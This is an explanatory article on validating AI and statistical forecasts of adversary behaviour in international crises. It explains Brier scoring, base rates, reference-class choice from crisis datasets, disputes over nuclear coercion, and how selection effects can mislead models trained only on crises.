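# Can machine forecasts of adversary behavior in rare crises be validated?

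## What a crisis forecast claims and what would count as validation

Crisis forecasting means predicting how a confrontation between states will develop, and in particular what the opposing government will do. Diplomats and intelligence analysts have long done this by judgment, and political scientists have added statistical models. Governments and firms now also build artificial-intelligence (AI) systems to do it, many of them based on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text. Such a system can produce a forecast in seconds and assign it a probability. An official who may have only hours to decide whether to move troops needs to know how far to trust that probability. Validating the system means collecting evidence to judge this. The evidence is a record of forecasts, fixed before the forecaster could know the outcome, that an outsider can compare with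 what happened in cases similar enough to the current one.

The International Crisis Behavior project, an academic catalogue of international crises, defines a crisis as a dispute in which leaders perceive a serious threat, limited time to respond and a real chance of fighting. This definition excludes most trade and diplomatic disputes. A crisis escalates when it reaches serious clashes or full-scale war.

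### Tools that stand in for foreign leaders

The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) spent two years developing a chatbot that lets analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers, according to The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprint of a January 2025 New York Times article. CIA analysts have long compiled profiles of leaders to predict their behavior, and the chatbot now helps them. The agency's chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, praised how quickly and cheaply it had gone into use. The article mentions no test of whether the virtual leaders' answers match what the real leaders later did. Nover's *Can the CIA's AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?* points out that the agency also kept quiet about the underlying technology and any role for contractors. The CIA may well have tested the tool in secret, but outsiders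 can't tell.

The CIA's use of AI has spread since then. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He also promised AI "coworkers" that will help draft key judgments but leave the thinking to analysts (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). That division of work may be hard to maintain, because a drafted judgment about an adversary's intentions already contains a forecast.

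More is public about Snow Globe, a war-gaming platform from In-Q-Tel, the nonprofit venture fund that the CIA helped found. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments with AI characters modeled on historical foreign leaders. The team built the characters using public information from sites such as Wikipedia about each leader's politics, style and preferences. In April 2025, six people played a game on the platform with AI assistants. Players rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average, and everyone who answered the survey agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate."

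Those ratings measure how the players felt about the assistants, not whether a simulated leader behaves like the real one. The team set out to study teamwork between people and machines, so it had no reason to check that. It also observed that the software produced plausible accounts of how the game's invented countries would act, even with very little background. Brennan and colleagues reasonably count this as a strength in a war game. For a forecaster it is a warning, because a model that can write convincingly about a country that does not exist can write just as convincingly, and wrongly, about one that does. In earlier trials, a small model also kept drifting toward diplomatic negotiation, even when its assigned character should have done something else.

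*ARENA* (2026), a simulation platform from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), models each leader as an AI agent with a five-layer psychological profile based on ratings by political psychologists. HCSS states that ARENA "is not a forecasting tool" and offers its findings as hypotheses. In HCSS's *Know Thy Enemy, Know Thyself* (2026), Jesse Kommandeur, Chiara Barontini and Tim Sweijs used ARENA to explore how seven leaders might respond if a ceasefire in Ukraine broke down. They combined four triggers with four outside shocks, such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, and ran each of the 16 scenarios ten times. In many of the 160 runs, Russia gained an advantage when Ukraine's supporters divided.

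Repeating a simulation 160 times shows more reliably what the simulation does. It adds no evidence that the real leaders would do the same, so HCSS's disclaimer is right. But the study also makes seven recommendations to NATO and European policymakers, and a busy reader can easily mistake a hypothesis for a prediction.

Published work on how to judge such systems is scarce. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened 79,954 records of research from 2018 to April 2026 and identified 12 papers that directly evaluate AI for foreign policy. They attribute part of this shortage to secrecy, since states hide where they use AI and vendors have commercial reasons not to publish failures. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame run on language models should inform crisis response until it has an auditable safety case, which is a documented argument that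 the use is safe and that others can inspect.

### A forecast to judge

In a hypothetical crisis, a neighboring state has massed troops near a border, and the defending government is considering whether to reinforce it. The government has bought a forecasting system from a firm, and the system gives a 90% chance that the adversary will stand down if the government reinforces the border.

The firm supports the forecast with the system's record on 30 past crises, six of which escalated. The firm had the system predict whether each one would escalate.

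| | Crisis escalated | Crisis did not escalate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System warned of escalation | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| System gave no warning | 2 | 23 | 25 |
| Total | 6 | 24 | 30 |

The system was right in 27 of 30 crises, or 90%, and the brochure puts this figure beside the 90% in the forecast. The two figures measure different things, though a hurried reader will take one as proof of the other. The system's record is the share of its yes-or-no calls about escalation that were correct, across crises in which governments made many different moves. The forecast gives the probability that the adversary will stand down if the government makes one particular move.

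Scoring the forecast also requires a definition of "standing down." An adversary could leave its troops in place for a year without firing a shot, which the firm's table would count as "no escalation" but which would hardly be standing down. An outsider could check a forecast that, within 30 days of the reinforcement, the adversary will withdraw the units it moved up and no serious clash will occur. Without a date and an observable test, the firm could claim success after almost any outcome short of war.

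### How to score a probability

The natural starting point is the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a defined set of past cases, before considering anything special about the present one. Of the firm's 30 crises, 6 escalated, so the base rate of escalation is 20%. A forecaster who predicted "no escalation" every time would have been right in the other 24, or 80%, but would have missed all 6 escalations. Counting correct forecasts is therefore misleading when the outcome of interest is uncommon.

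Probabilities need a different measure, and the usual one is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities of escalation in four crises:

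| Stated probability | What happened | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Escalated | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| 30% | Did not escalate | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| 10% | Did not escalate | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |
| 20% | Escalated | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.78, and dividing by four gives a Brier score of 0.195. This is a little better than the 0.25 the forecaster would have scored by answering 50% every time. Most of the score comes from the last crisis. If the forecaster had said 40% there instead of 20%, the score would have fallen to 0.125.

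Squaring the gap has a useful consequence. If an event's true probability is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the score to expect is

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The second term reflects the uncertainty of the event and doesn't depend on *q*. The first term is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. But an exaggeration can add little to the score. If the adversary's real chance of standing down is 80% and the forecast is 90%, the expected score rises by (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, from 0.16 to 0.17. For an official weighing the risk of war, though, the difference between a 10% and a 20% chance of failure is large.

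The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if stated probabilities match frequencies, so that events given 80% happen about 80% of the time. A forecaster discriminates well by giving higher probabilities to the cases where the event happens than to those where it does not. It is possible to do either without the other. Six of the firm's 30 crises escalated, so someone who gave each crisis a 20% chance of escalation would be perfectly calibrated on that set but have no discrimination, because every crisis got the same probability. Someone who gave 55% to the six that escalated and 45% to the other 24 would have perfect discrimination but poor calibration. This second forecaster would have the worse Brier score, 0.2025 against 0.16.

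### Four claims a developer might make

When a firm calls its system accurate, it could mean several things, and each calls for different evidence.

The most modest claim is that the system beats the base rate. The invented system got 27 of the 30 crises right, and the fair comparison is with the lazy forecaster's 24, not the 15 expected from coin-tossing. The system correctly warned of four escalations that the lazy forecaster missed, but it also raised one false alarm, so its net lead is three. If each warning counts as a forecast of 100% and each silence as 0%, its Brier score is 0.10, which is better than the 0.16 for a constant forecast of 20%. The system therefore beat the base rate on these 30 crises, but whether its lead of three could be luck depends on how many independent cases they represent.

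A firm might instead claim that its system ranks dangerous crises above safe ones. One way to check this is to pair each crisis that escalated with each one that did not. Six crises escalated and 24 did not, which gives 144 pairs. In 92 pairs, the system warned only about the crisis that escalated. In two, it warned only about the one that did not, and in the remaining 50 it treated both alike. Counting each tie as half, it scores 117 out of 144, or about 81%, where guessing would give 50%. That is respectable, but all 144 pairs draw on the same six escalations, so one more miss would have lowered the score noticeably. A ranking of this quality could help a ministry decide which of several disputes deserves its best analysts, but it would not show how likely any of them is to end in war.

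That takes calibration, which the firm's record can't show because the system gave yes-or-no answers in the 30 past crises and now gives a percentage. To find out whether its 90% means 90%, one would have to collect many forecasts of about 90% and count how often the event followed. The closest evidence in the table is the 25 crises in which the system gave no warning, two of which escalated. An official who hears "no escalation" from this system should therefore remember that serious fighting followed that answer in 8% of past cases.

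The official needs the claim that is hardest to support, a conditional forecast such as "If the border is reinforced, the adversary stands down." A conditional forecast is a forecast of what will happen if a stated condition comes about, in this case the government's own move. Even a well-calibrated 90% would not settle whether to reinforce. If the adversary would stand down with 88% probability anyway, reinforcement adds only two percentage points and may carry risks of its own. If the probability without reinforcement is 40%, the move could prevent a war. The official needs both probabilities but can observe at most one outcome, because the government either reinforces the border or does not. The firm's table cannot supply the missing probability, since it does not record which governments reinforced anything.

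These claims do not build strictly on one another. The forecaster who gave 55% and 45% ranked every crisis correctly but still had a worse Brier score than the base rate. But evidence gets harder to find as the claims move from beating a simple rule toward predicting an opponent's reply, and a firm's success at the first does not establish that it can do the second.

### Why hurricanes are easier

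Weather forecasting shows what validation looks like when conditions favor it. The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in its operations in June 2025. In August 2026, a Google DeepMind paper in *Nature* found that the company's model forecast three days ahead as well as earlier models forecast two days ahead, according to an AFP report, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (eNCA, 2026). When Hurricane Isaias approached the United States that October, conventional models first forecast a track toward southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model forecast landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the outset, and the storm came ashore there, near Destin, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026).

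Meteorologists do not have to rely on Isaias, because every season brings new storms whose forecasts anyone can compare with the storms' actual positions a few days later. By the end of the 2025 Atlantic season, its first in official use, the DeepMind model had a record that placed it among the best. Forecasters also know where it fails. Dan Brown of the hurricane center told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" their projections from one run to the next, so specialists must decide which models to trust for a given storm and how to blend them. Physics helps too, since the AI models trained on a baseline from models that solve the equations of the atmosphere, while no comparable equations describe how a head of government behaves.

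International crises are rarer than storms. A storm forecasting system can collect hundreds of scored predictions in a season, while the invented firm had to search the past to find 30 crises, only six of which escalated. The government at the border cannot wait for more crises to test the firm's forecasts.

A storm also does not respond to its forecast. If a governor orders an evacuation because of a forecast, the hurricane keeps its course and the forecast remains as easy to check. At the border, the forecast may lead the government to reinforce, and the adversary will react to the reinforcement. The adversary may also lie about its aims. Brookings' *Uncomfortable ground truths* makes the same distinction between predicting natural events and predicting human behavior, and advises particular caution about basing recommendations to national-security leaders on predictions of human behavior.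 Pozniak and Sania add that governments keep their preferences partly private and actively misrepresent them, so the truth may stay in dispute even after the crisis. If the troops go home, they may have yielded to the reinforcement, or they may have come only for an exercise. Simulated opponents may miss some of this. In the wargame behind NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), off-the-shelf models in the adversary's role tended to act too rationally and to reflect too little of a leader's psychology or a regime's own incentives.

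Pozniak and Sania think that narrow, well-specified tasks can still be scored, even if no score captures diplomatic judgment as a whole. A yes-or-no forecast with a date and an agreed test is such a task. But success on one set of crises may not carry over to another. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) followed language models through the early stages of that year's Middle East conflict and found them generally more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on politically ambiguous ones with many actors. Hurricanes all obey the same physics, but a naval blockade and a standoff between nuclear-armed neighbors may have little in common, and the firm's 30 cases could include both. The value of its record as evidence about this border depends on how many of those cases resemble the situation there.

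## Choosing comparable past crises and finding the base rate

Forecasters take the base rate from a reference class, the set of past cases they treat as comparable to the present one. For the border crisis, the historical chance of avoiding serious fighting can range from about 30% to about 80% depending on the class they choose, before the firm's system contributes anything.

The widest possible class is every pair of countries in every year. The world's roughly 195 states form about 19,000 pairs, and very few of them fight in a given year. Rao (2026), in *Revenge of the Experts*, calls this rate almost useless, because most pairs, such as Indonesia and Bolivia, have no dispute and no forces on the move. A forecaster could predict peace for every pair and be right more than 99% of the time without knowing anything about a border where troops have gathered. Rao adds that most published statistical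 models of conflict nevertheless include all pairs, so a high accuracy figure from such a model may mean very little. Once troops are moving and leaders are setting deadlines, an analyst needs to know how often such situations get worse, which requires a list of past crises.

### How a case gets into the records

The usual list of past crises is the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) project's catalogue. Its newest release, *Version 16*, covers 512 crises from 1918 to 2021. It also lists 1,131 crisis actors, meaning states whose leaders believed they were in a crisis, and 1,000 pairs of opposing states.

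The project includes a case based on what leaders perceived. According to its codebook, *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld 2003), researchers search diaries, memoirs and speeches for the moment when a state's top decision-makers first perceived the threat, time pressure and risk of fighting that define a crisis. They then record which of nine types of trigger, ranging from a verbal protest to an armed attack, set the crisis off. They also record the gravest threat that any of the states perceived and the level of violence (none, minor clashes, serious clashes or full-scale war). In July 1951, for example, Pakistan set off a crisis for India by moving a brigade to within 15 miles of the Poonch district of Kashmir. The codebook classes that trigger as a nonviolent military act, and the massing of troops in the invented border crisis would get the same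 label.

This catalogue leaves out confrontations in which leaders felt threatened and hurried but did not yet expect fighting. *Near crises in world politics* (Iakhnis and James, 2019) collects 86 of these from 1918 to 2015. Two researchers independently searched the news for each month, and the team dropped about half of the candidates at that stage. It then reviewed scholarly sources on the rest, sent disputed cases to an area expert, and admitted about a quarter of those it reviewed. The list includes the shooting down of an American U-2 spy plane over the Soviet Union in 1960 and a Sino-Indian confrontation that lasted from June 1986 to June 1987.

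Iakhnis and James warn that studying escalation only through cases that have already become crises can bias the results. The main catalogue held 476 crises when they wrote. If, for example, 200 of those had escalated further and none of the 86 near crises had, including the near crises would lower the escalation rate from 42% to 36%. But the defending government at the border already expects that it may have to fight, so full crises match its situation better.

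*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) counts threats instead of crises. The dataset contains 210 episodes in which one state explicitly demanded that another change the status quo and threatened force if it refused. Political scientists call this compellence, as opposed to deterrence, which aims to stop an opponent from acting. Sechser left out threats between states already at war, threats against rebel groups, and warnings against actions not yet taken, such as China's 1950 warning to the United States not to cross the 38th parallel in Korea. He kept bluffs and ultimatums that the challenger hoped the target would reject, because a government facing a threat often cannot tell that it is insincere. Anyone assembling cases to test a forecaster should keep insincere threats for the same reason.

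The two collections can treat the same event differently. In 1996 Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on the disputed islet of Imia and warning each other off. The ICB catalogue lists a crisis between them in the Aegean that year. Sechser excluded the episode because each side had already taken what it claimed, so the other could comply by doing nothing. Sechser counted the Soviet Union's 1956 threat against Britain and France over Suez as two episodes, one for each target.

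### Base rates for the border

Rao used the ICB data to calculate how often crises after 1945 turned violent. About a quarter involved no violence and about a third only minor clashes. Another quarter reached serious clashes, and 17% became full-scale wars. About 42% therefore escalated to serious clashes or war, but the rate varied greatly with how the crisis began and what leaders thought was at stake.

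| Crises after 1945 | Escalated | Did not escalate |
|---|---|---|
| All crises | 42% | 58% |
| Began with a violent act | 61% | 39% |
| Began with a nonviolent military move | 19% | 81% |
| Began with a verbal, political or economic act | 23% | 77% |
| Leaders saw an existential threat | 69% | 31% |
| Leaders saw a lesser threat | 37% | 63% |

We assume for now that avoiding escalation is the same as standing down. Adversaries stood down in 58% of all post-1945 crises, so the firm's forecast of 90% is 32 percentage points above that base rate. In crises that began with a nonviolent military move, they stood down 81% of the time, and the forecast is only nine points higher. The forecast implies a 10% risk that the adversary won't stand down, which is about a quarter of the 42% risk in the first group and half of the 19% risk in the second.

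The narrower class is the better starting point here because Rao's figures imply that roughly half of all post-1945 crises began with violence, and no one has yet fired a shot at this border. The government also knows the trigger on the first day. The stakes are harder to use because they depend on what the adversary's leaders privately believe, which historians may learn only from memoirs. If those leaders did regard the dispute as a matter of national survival, two base rates for escalation in the table would apply, 19% and 69%. Averaging them would not give the rate the analyst needs, which is the rate for crises with both features, and there may be few such crises.

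Even 81% is probably too high for this forecast, which requires the adversary to withdraw within 30 days, not just avoid serious clashes. Sechser's data measure something closer to withdrawal. If the defending government reinforced the border and also demanded, under threat of force, that the neighbor pull its troops back, the episode could count as a compellent threat. Targets complied in full with 87 of the 210 threats in the data, or 41%. They did so in 50% of cases when the challenger mobilized troops or staged conspicuous maneuvers after making the threat, and in 12.5% when it did not. These episodes go back to 1918 and have no 30-day limit, so they don't settle the base rate either, but a government that had seen only the 81% would be badly prepared if the neighbor's troops stayed.

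The table can also be used to check the firm's test set, in which six of 30 crises escalated. Thirty crises drawn at random from all those since 1945 would have included 12 or 13 that escalated, while 30 that began with nonviolent military moves would have included about six. The firm may have chosen relevant cases or just ones that stayed quiet. The buyer should ask for its selection rule and a list of the crises that the rule excluded.

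### What each filter costs

Each filter that narrows the class makes the remaining crises more like the border case but leaves fewer of them. *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* (Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues, 2024) counted 300 crises between 1963 and 2019. Rao gives percentages without counts, so the shares below are invented. Suppose a quarter of the 300 crises began with a nonviolent military move, half of those were between neighbors, and in half of those the state that moved had the larger army.

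| Filter | Crises left | Escalations expected at 19% |
|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent military trigger | 75 | 14 |
| Also between neighbors | 38 | 7 |
| Also with a stronger challenger | 19 | 4 |

After three reasonable filters, one more or one fewer escalation changes the base rate by five percentage points. These filters do not yet account for nuclear weapons, allies, or how the defending state responded.

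In a study of real crises, Beardsley and colleagues divided the opening of each crisis into the challenger's trigger, the defender's response and the challenger's counter-response. They classed each step as violent or nonviolent, which gives eight possible sequences. If 300 crises were spread evenly across these sequences, each would have fewer than 40. The team then tested whether features such as military spending, alliances or democracy changed how states responded to one another, and the data supported 5 of 18 hypotheses. The researchers were not surprised that so many failed, given the demands their tests placed on the data. A hypothesis that fails in such a study may be false, or there may be too few cases to show that it is true.

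Small classes also give a seller room to shop around. A firm could try different regions, decades and types of government until it found 19 closely matched crises of which only one had escalated. It could then advertise a 95% base rate for peace, beside which a forecast of 90% looks cautious. A standard statistical remedy is to pull the rate for the small class toward the rate for a larger one, by adding imaginary cases that behave like the larger class. If the analyst adds 20 cases with the 19% escalation rate for nonviolent military triggers, the estimate becomes

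(1 + 20 × 0.19) / (19 + 20) ≈ 12%.

The chance of avoiding escalation falls from 95% to 88%. With only five imaginary cases it would be 92%. No formula determines how many imaginary cases to add, because that depends on the analyst's judgment of how closely the larger class resembles the present crisis. The analyst should therefore choose and record both the class and the number of imaginary cases before seeing the system's forecast. Giving the official the results for two or three defensible classes is more honest than a single figure.

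### Different crises and returning rivals

Any class large enough to be useful will contain very different events. The ICB catalogue includes both the Cuban missile crisis and the "cod wars" of the 1970s between Britain and Iceland over fishing. Filtering by trigger does not remove this variety. A brigade on the move in 1951 and an armored force massing under constant satellite surveillance today are both nonviolent military moves, but the modern defender sees much more and has less time. Even crises between the same two states may not be comparable. India and Pakistan had no nuclear weapons in 1951, but both do now. Limiting the class to recent decades would help, but it would discard most of the cases. The newest ICB release also stops in 2021, which leaves out nearly five years of changes in weapons and leaders.

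The cases are also not independent. The ICB project groups many of its crises into 39 protracted conflicts, in which the same opponents confront each other repeatedly. In April 1973 Israel put its forces on full alert because it expected an Egyptian attack. None came, and the crisis subsided in late June, but Egypt attacked in October. A spreadsheet would list a peaceful crisis and a war in separate rows, although both belonged to the same confrontation and involved the same leaders.

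Sechser's data are similarly concentrated. The 210 episodes involve 242 pairings of a challenger with a target, and the ten most frequent challengers account for 160 of them, about two-thirds. Japan alone appears 28 times, mostly because of its threats against China, the Soviet Union and Mongolia in the 1930s. The counting rules add to the repetition. Britain and France made several threats against Germany over reparations after the First World War, and each counts as a separate episode, whereas a long list of Japanese demands on China in 1936 counts once because Japan made a single threat of force to back them. A model that learned how Japan behaved in the 1930s could score well on many of these cases without learning much about other challengers.

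Researchers can partly correct for this. Beardsley and colleagues widened their margins of error to allow for links between observations from the same crisis. Their correction still treats two successive crises between the same rivals as unrelated, even if the loser of one was determined not to back down in the next. For the invented firm, 30 crises would be weaker evidence than they appear if ten came from one rivalry, though they might be more useful if that rivalry were the one at this border.

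### Whether nuclear weapons help in coercion

Political scientists have argued for more than a decade over whether nuclear weapons help a state get its way, and much of the disagreement comes from which cases they count. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, argued that the state with the larger arsenal wins more often because it expects to suffer less in a nuclear war and can therefore run a greater risk of one. The evidence was 52 nuclear crisis dyads built on the ICB data. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter in Kroenig's 2018 book, reports that the superior states were more than ten times as likely as the inferior ones to achieve their basic goals. That is a very large effect from a small sample. Higgins, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, describes the data as 26 disputes between pairs of states, because each dispute is entered twice,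 once from each side. When one side's victory is usually the other's defeat, the second entry adds little information.

The threats in Sechser's dataset show the opposite pattern. Nuclear-armed states that threatened opponents without nuclear weapons succeeded 6 times in 33, or 18%. Threats without that advantage succeeded 81 times in 177, or 46%. In 2013 Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann published a fuller statistical analysis of the same dataset in the same journal issue as Kroenig's article, and found that nuclear-armed states were no more likely than others to make successful compellent threats.

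Both results could be correct, because Kroenig and Sechser asked different questions. Kroenig mainly compared larger arsenals with smaller ones in crises where both sides had nuclear weapons. Sechser compared having nuclear weapons with not having them, regardless of arsenal size. They also defined success differently. In 1990 Iraq rejected the American demand to leave Kuwait, and a coalition then drove its army out. Sechser counts that as a failed threat because Iraq did not comply, but a study of whether states achieve their goals in crises would count it as an American victory. Kroenig's measure can also credit a state that merely kept what it already had, which is a success for deterrence, not compellence. Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, make that distinction central to their case against nuclear superiority, arguing that its supporters treat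 weapons suited to preventing attack as tools for extracting concessions.

It is also unclear how many of the cases were about nuclear weapons. Of Sechser's six successes, only the Soviet threat against France in 1956 plausibly invoked nuclear use. The 177 cases in the comparison group include all the threats made before 1945, when no state had the bomb and Germany and Japan were taking territory from weaker neighbors. Kroenig's cases have a similar problem, since two nuclear-armed states can confront each other without either considering the use of those weapons.

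The two sides debated their findings on the political science blog Duck of Minerva in March 2013. Kroenig (2013) called the compellent-threats dataset untested and its results "bizarre." In 10 of 29 statistical models in Sechser and Fuhrmann's online appendix, a challenger's nuclear weapons were associated with significantly less success, and in several models so was conventional strength. Kroenig concluded that the coding must favor weak states and that scholars should not use the data. A surprising result is a good reason to check the coding, but it does not show that the coding is wrong. The pattern was also fragile, since the other 19 models showed no such significant effect. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) reviews studies that find nuclear weapons have no effect, a limited effect or a substantial one, and attributes the differences partly to the choice of cases, models and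 coding rules. Its own explanation is that nuclear crises do not all work the same way, which would make any single average misleading.

The firm's choice of dataset could therefore determine what its system learns. If the defending state had nuclear weapons and the neighbor did not, a system trained on Kroenig's cases might raise its estimated probability that the neighbor backs down, while one trained on Sechser's might lower it. Both systems could fit their own data very well.

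Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) responded to Kroenig in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*. They addressed the puzzle about conventional strength by arguing that bargaining theory predicts no simple link between power and successful threats, because strong states can demand more and larger demands are harder to accept. This is a good defense of the dataset, but it weakens the conclusion that nuclear weapons do not help. If nuclear-armed states also demand more, their threats could fail often even though the weapons strengthen their bargaining position. Some of their opponents may also give way before anyone makes a threat, and neither dataset would include those successes.

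## Allowing for how crises come about

Crisis datasets omit the cases in which deterrence worked so well that nobody made a threat. This omission distorts findings because a leader's expectations about resistance influence both whether a crisis begins and how it ends. The distortion, called a selection effect, may explain why two pairs of scholars studied the same crises and reached opposite conclusions about whether threats work.

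### Two counts of the same crises

The political scientists Paul Huth and Bruce Russett collected 58 crises between 1885 and 1983 in which a challenger threatened one state and a defender threatened to fight on that state's behalf. They counted the defender as having failed if the challenger used substantial force or won major concessions by threatening it. By their count, defenders succeeded 34 times, or 59%.

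In *Deterrence*, Lebow and Stein (1990) re-examined the cases. According to Fearon's *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (2002), they used the same basic definition of deterrence but accepted only about 10 cases as genuine and counted at most two of those as successes.

Much of the gap came from how each pair judged intentions. Huth and Russett looked at visible behavior, such as official statements and troop movements. Lebow and Stein wanted historical evidence that the challenger seriously meant to attack and the defender to resist. For example, they found no sign that the Soviet Union was planning to attack Turkey after the Second World War, so they dropped the case. Huth and Russett had included it because British intelligence reports from March 1946 described threatening Soviet troop movements.

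*Testing Deterrence Theory* (Huth and Russett, 1990) replied that for many crises the documents needed to establish intentions do not exist. It also argued that keeping only "serious" attackers biases the sample, because a researcher who knows that no attack came may conclude that nobody planned one, and so discard a case in which deterrence worked. Requiring the defender to have shown resolve confuses an attempt at deterrence with the conditions that help it succeed. Huth and Russett added that their statistical models fitted 78% of the cases in their 1984 study and 84% in the 1988 one. Predicting success every time would have been right in 59% of the 58 crises, so 84% is a real improvement, but they fitted the model to the same crises it was predicting.

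Their objections to Lebow and Stein's method are strong, but a list that includes bluffers will make threats look more effective, because a bluffer would have backed down anyway. Some outcomes also don't fit a single label. When Hitler wanted to attack Czechoslovakia in 1938, Britain and France hinted at war but also gave him the Sudetenland. Fearon observes that they prevented an imminent attack through deterrence and concession at the same time. The firm's border forecast would be hard to score for the same reason if the neighbor withdrew its troops after the defending government had both sent reinforcements and made a concession.

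### Why credible threats can fail more often

Fearon thinks the argument over coding hid a more basic mistake. Both pairs of scholars treated their crises as a test of deterrence as a whole, but a crisis begins only after general deterrence has failed to keep a state from making a challenge. Immediate deterrence is the attempt to stop a state that has already made one, and evidence about it can give the wrong answer about general deterrence.

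A leader who makes a public threat and then backs down may face criticism at home, which political scientists call an audience cost. Before making the threat, the leader therefore considers how likely the defender is to resist. If resistance looks unlikely, even a state with little desire for war may issue a challenge. If resistance looks likely, most such states don't, and the states that still issue a challenge tend to be unusually determined.

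When the defender responds, it has little reason to bluff if it believes the challenger is determined, so its threat is a good sign that it will fight. But the challenger expected resistance and made its challenge anyway, so the threat often fails. Where the challenger expected little resistance, the defender has more reason to bluff and its threat is less believable. The threat may still work, because many of these challengers were hoping for an easy gain and will not risk a war.

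A more credible threat should work at least as well against the same challenger in the same crisis, so credibility does not cause the failures. But a researcher who compares different crises is also comparing different kinds of challengers. By keeping the cases with the most credible threats, Lebow and Stein would have kept the challengers who were hardest to deter.

The crisis of July 1914 illustrates this. Austria expected Serbia to fight, so Serbia's mobilization was believable and changed nothing. German leaders were less sure that Russia would fight and thought British intervention even less likely. When a British warning reached Berlin on July 29, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, twice cabled Vienna to urge restraint, but by then it was too late. In the 1903 dispute over Venezuela's debts, German diplomats expected no American resistance. The United States then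 massed warships in the Caribbean, and Germany accepted arbitration, although it is doubtful that President Theodore Roosevelt would have gone to war. These cases fit the theory, but Fearon chose them, and no one can test the claim that an earlier British warning might have worked.

*Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (Fearon 1994) had already tested the idea on Huth and Russett's 58 crises. If the idea is right, a defender that shows signs of commitment the challenger can see beforehand should be more willing to fight, but its threats should also be more likely to fail. The table shows correlations, which range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The first column covers only the 24 crises in which deterrence failed and the defender had to choose whether to fight.

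| Tie between the defender and the threatened state | Defender fights | Threat succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| Geographic closeness | 0.44 | −0.17 |
| Trade | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Arms supplies | −0.20 | 0.14 |

These results modestly support the theory. The sign reverses as predicted for every tie except trade, which is three of the four. All the correlations in the second column are small enough to arise by chance in 58 cases, though the effect of alliances was statistically significant once Fearon accounted for other factors.

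A larger difference appears when the crises are divided by the relative strength of the two sides. When a minor power challenged and a major power defended, the defender's threat succeeded in 18 of 20 crises, compared with 16 of the other 38. Fearon argues that the minor powers were probing over issues that they thought the major power might not care about, and stopped when it showed that it did. Fear of losing alone doesn't explain why they backed down, because they knew they were weaker before they issued the challenge.

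### A reversal in numbers

Commitment can prevent attacks and still look harmful in a list of crises. In an invented example, 100 potential challengers face defenders visibly committed to fighting, and another 100 face defenders whose commitment is uncertain. Each group contains 20 determined challengers and 80 opportunists. The defenders answer every challenge with a threat.

| | Committed defender | Uncertain defender |
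|---|---|---|
| Determined states that challenge | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Opportunists that challenge | 2 of 80 | 40 of 80 |
| Crises | 12 | 60 |
| Determined challengers that back down | 2 of 10 | 2 of 20 |
| Opportunists that back down | 2 of 2 | 36 of 40 |
| Threats that succeed | 4 of 12 (33%) | 38 of 60 (63%) |
| Attacks per 100 potential challengers | 8 | 22 |

Commitment keeps most opportunists and half the determined states from challenging, and it makes both kinds of challenger more likely to back down, so attacks fall from 22 to 8. Yet someone who saw only the crises would find that threats by committed defenders succeed about half as often as threats by uncommitted ones. This is because determined states make up 10 of the 12 challengers that committed defenders face, but only 20 of the 60 that uncommitted defenders face.

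### What a system trained only on crises would learn

Suppose a developer trains a forecasting system on these 72 crises, using only whether each defender was visibly committed as input. The system learns to forecast a 67% chance of attack when the defender was committed and 37% when it was not. As long as states keep entering crises in the same way, both forecasts will be well calibrated, and a test on new crises will reveal no problem.

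Now suppose a government asks whether it should publicly commit to defending an ally. Commitment cuts the risk of attack from 22% to 8%, mostly by preventing crises. The system has no record of crises that never happened, so someone who reads the two figures as cause and effect would wrongly conclude that commitment nearly doubles the risk.

The same mistake can occur after a crisis has begun. Suppose an uncertain defender makes its threat as convincing as a committed defender's. It still faces the 20 determined states and 40 opportunists that have already challenged it. At the rates in the first column, 4 of the determined states and all 40 opportunists would back down. The risk of attack would fall from 37% to 27%, but the system would forecast a rise to 67%.

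A change in who enters crises can also make the forecasts wrong. If censors learned to hide a leader's retreats from the public, bluffing would become less risky for the leader. Perhaps 30 opportunists, instead of 2, would then probe the committed defenders. There would still be 8 attacks, but in 40 crises, so the risk of attack in each would be 20%. The system would keep forecasting 67% until its developer had collected enough new crises to notice the change.

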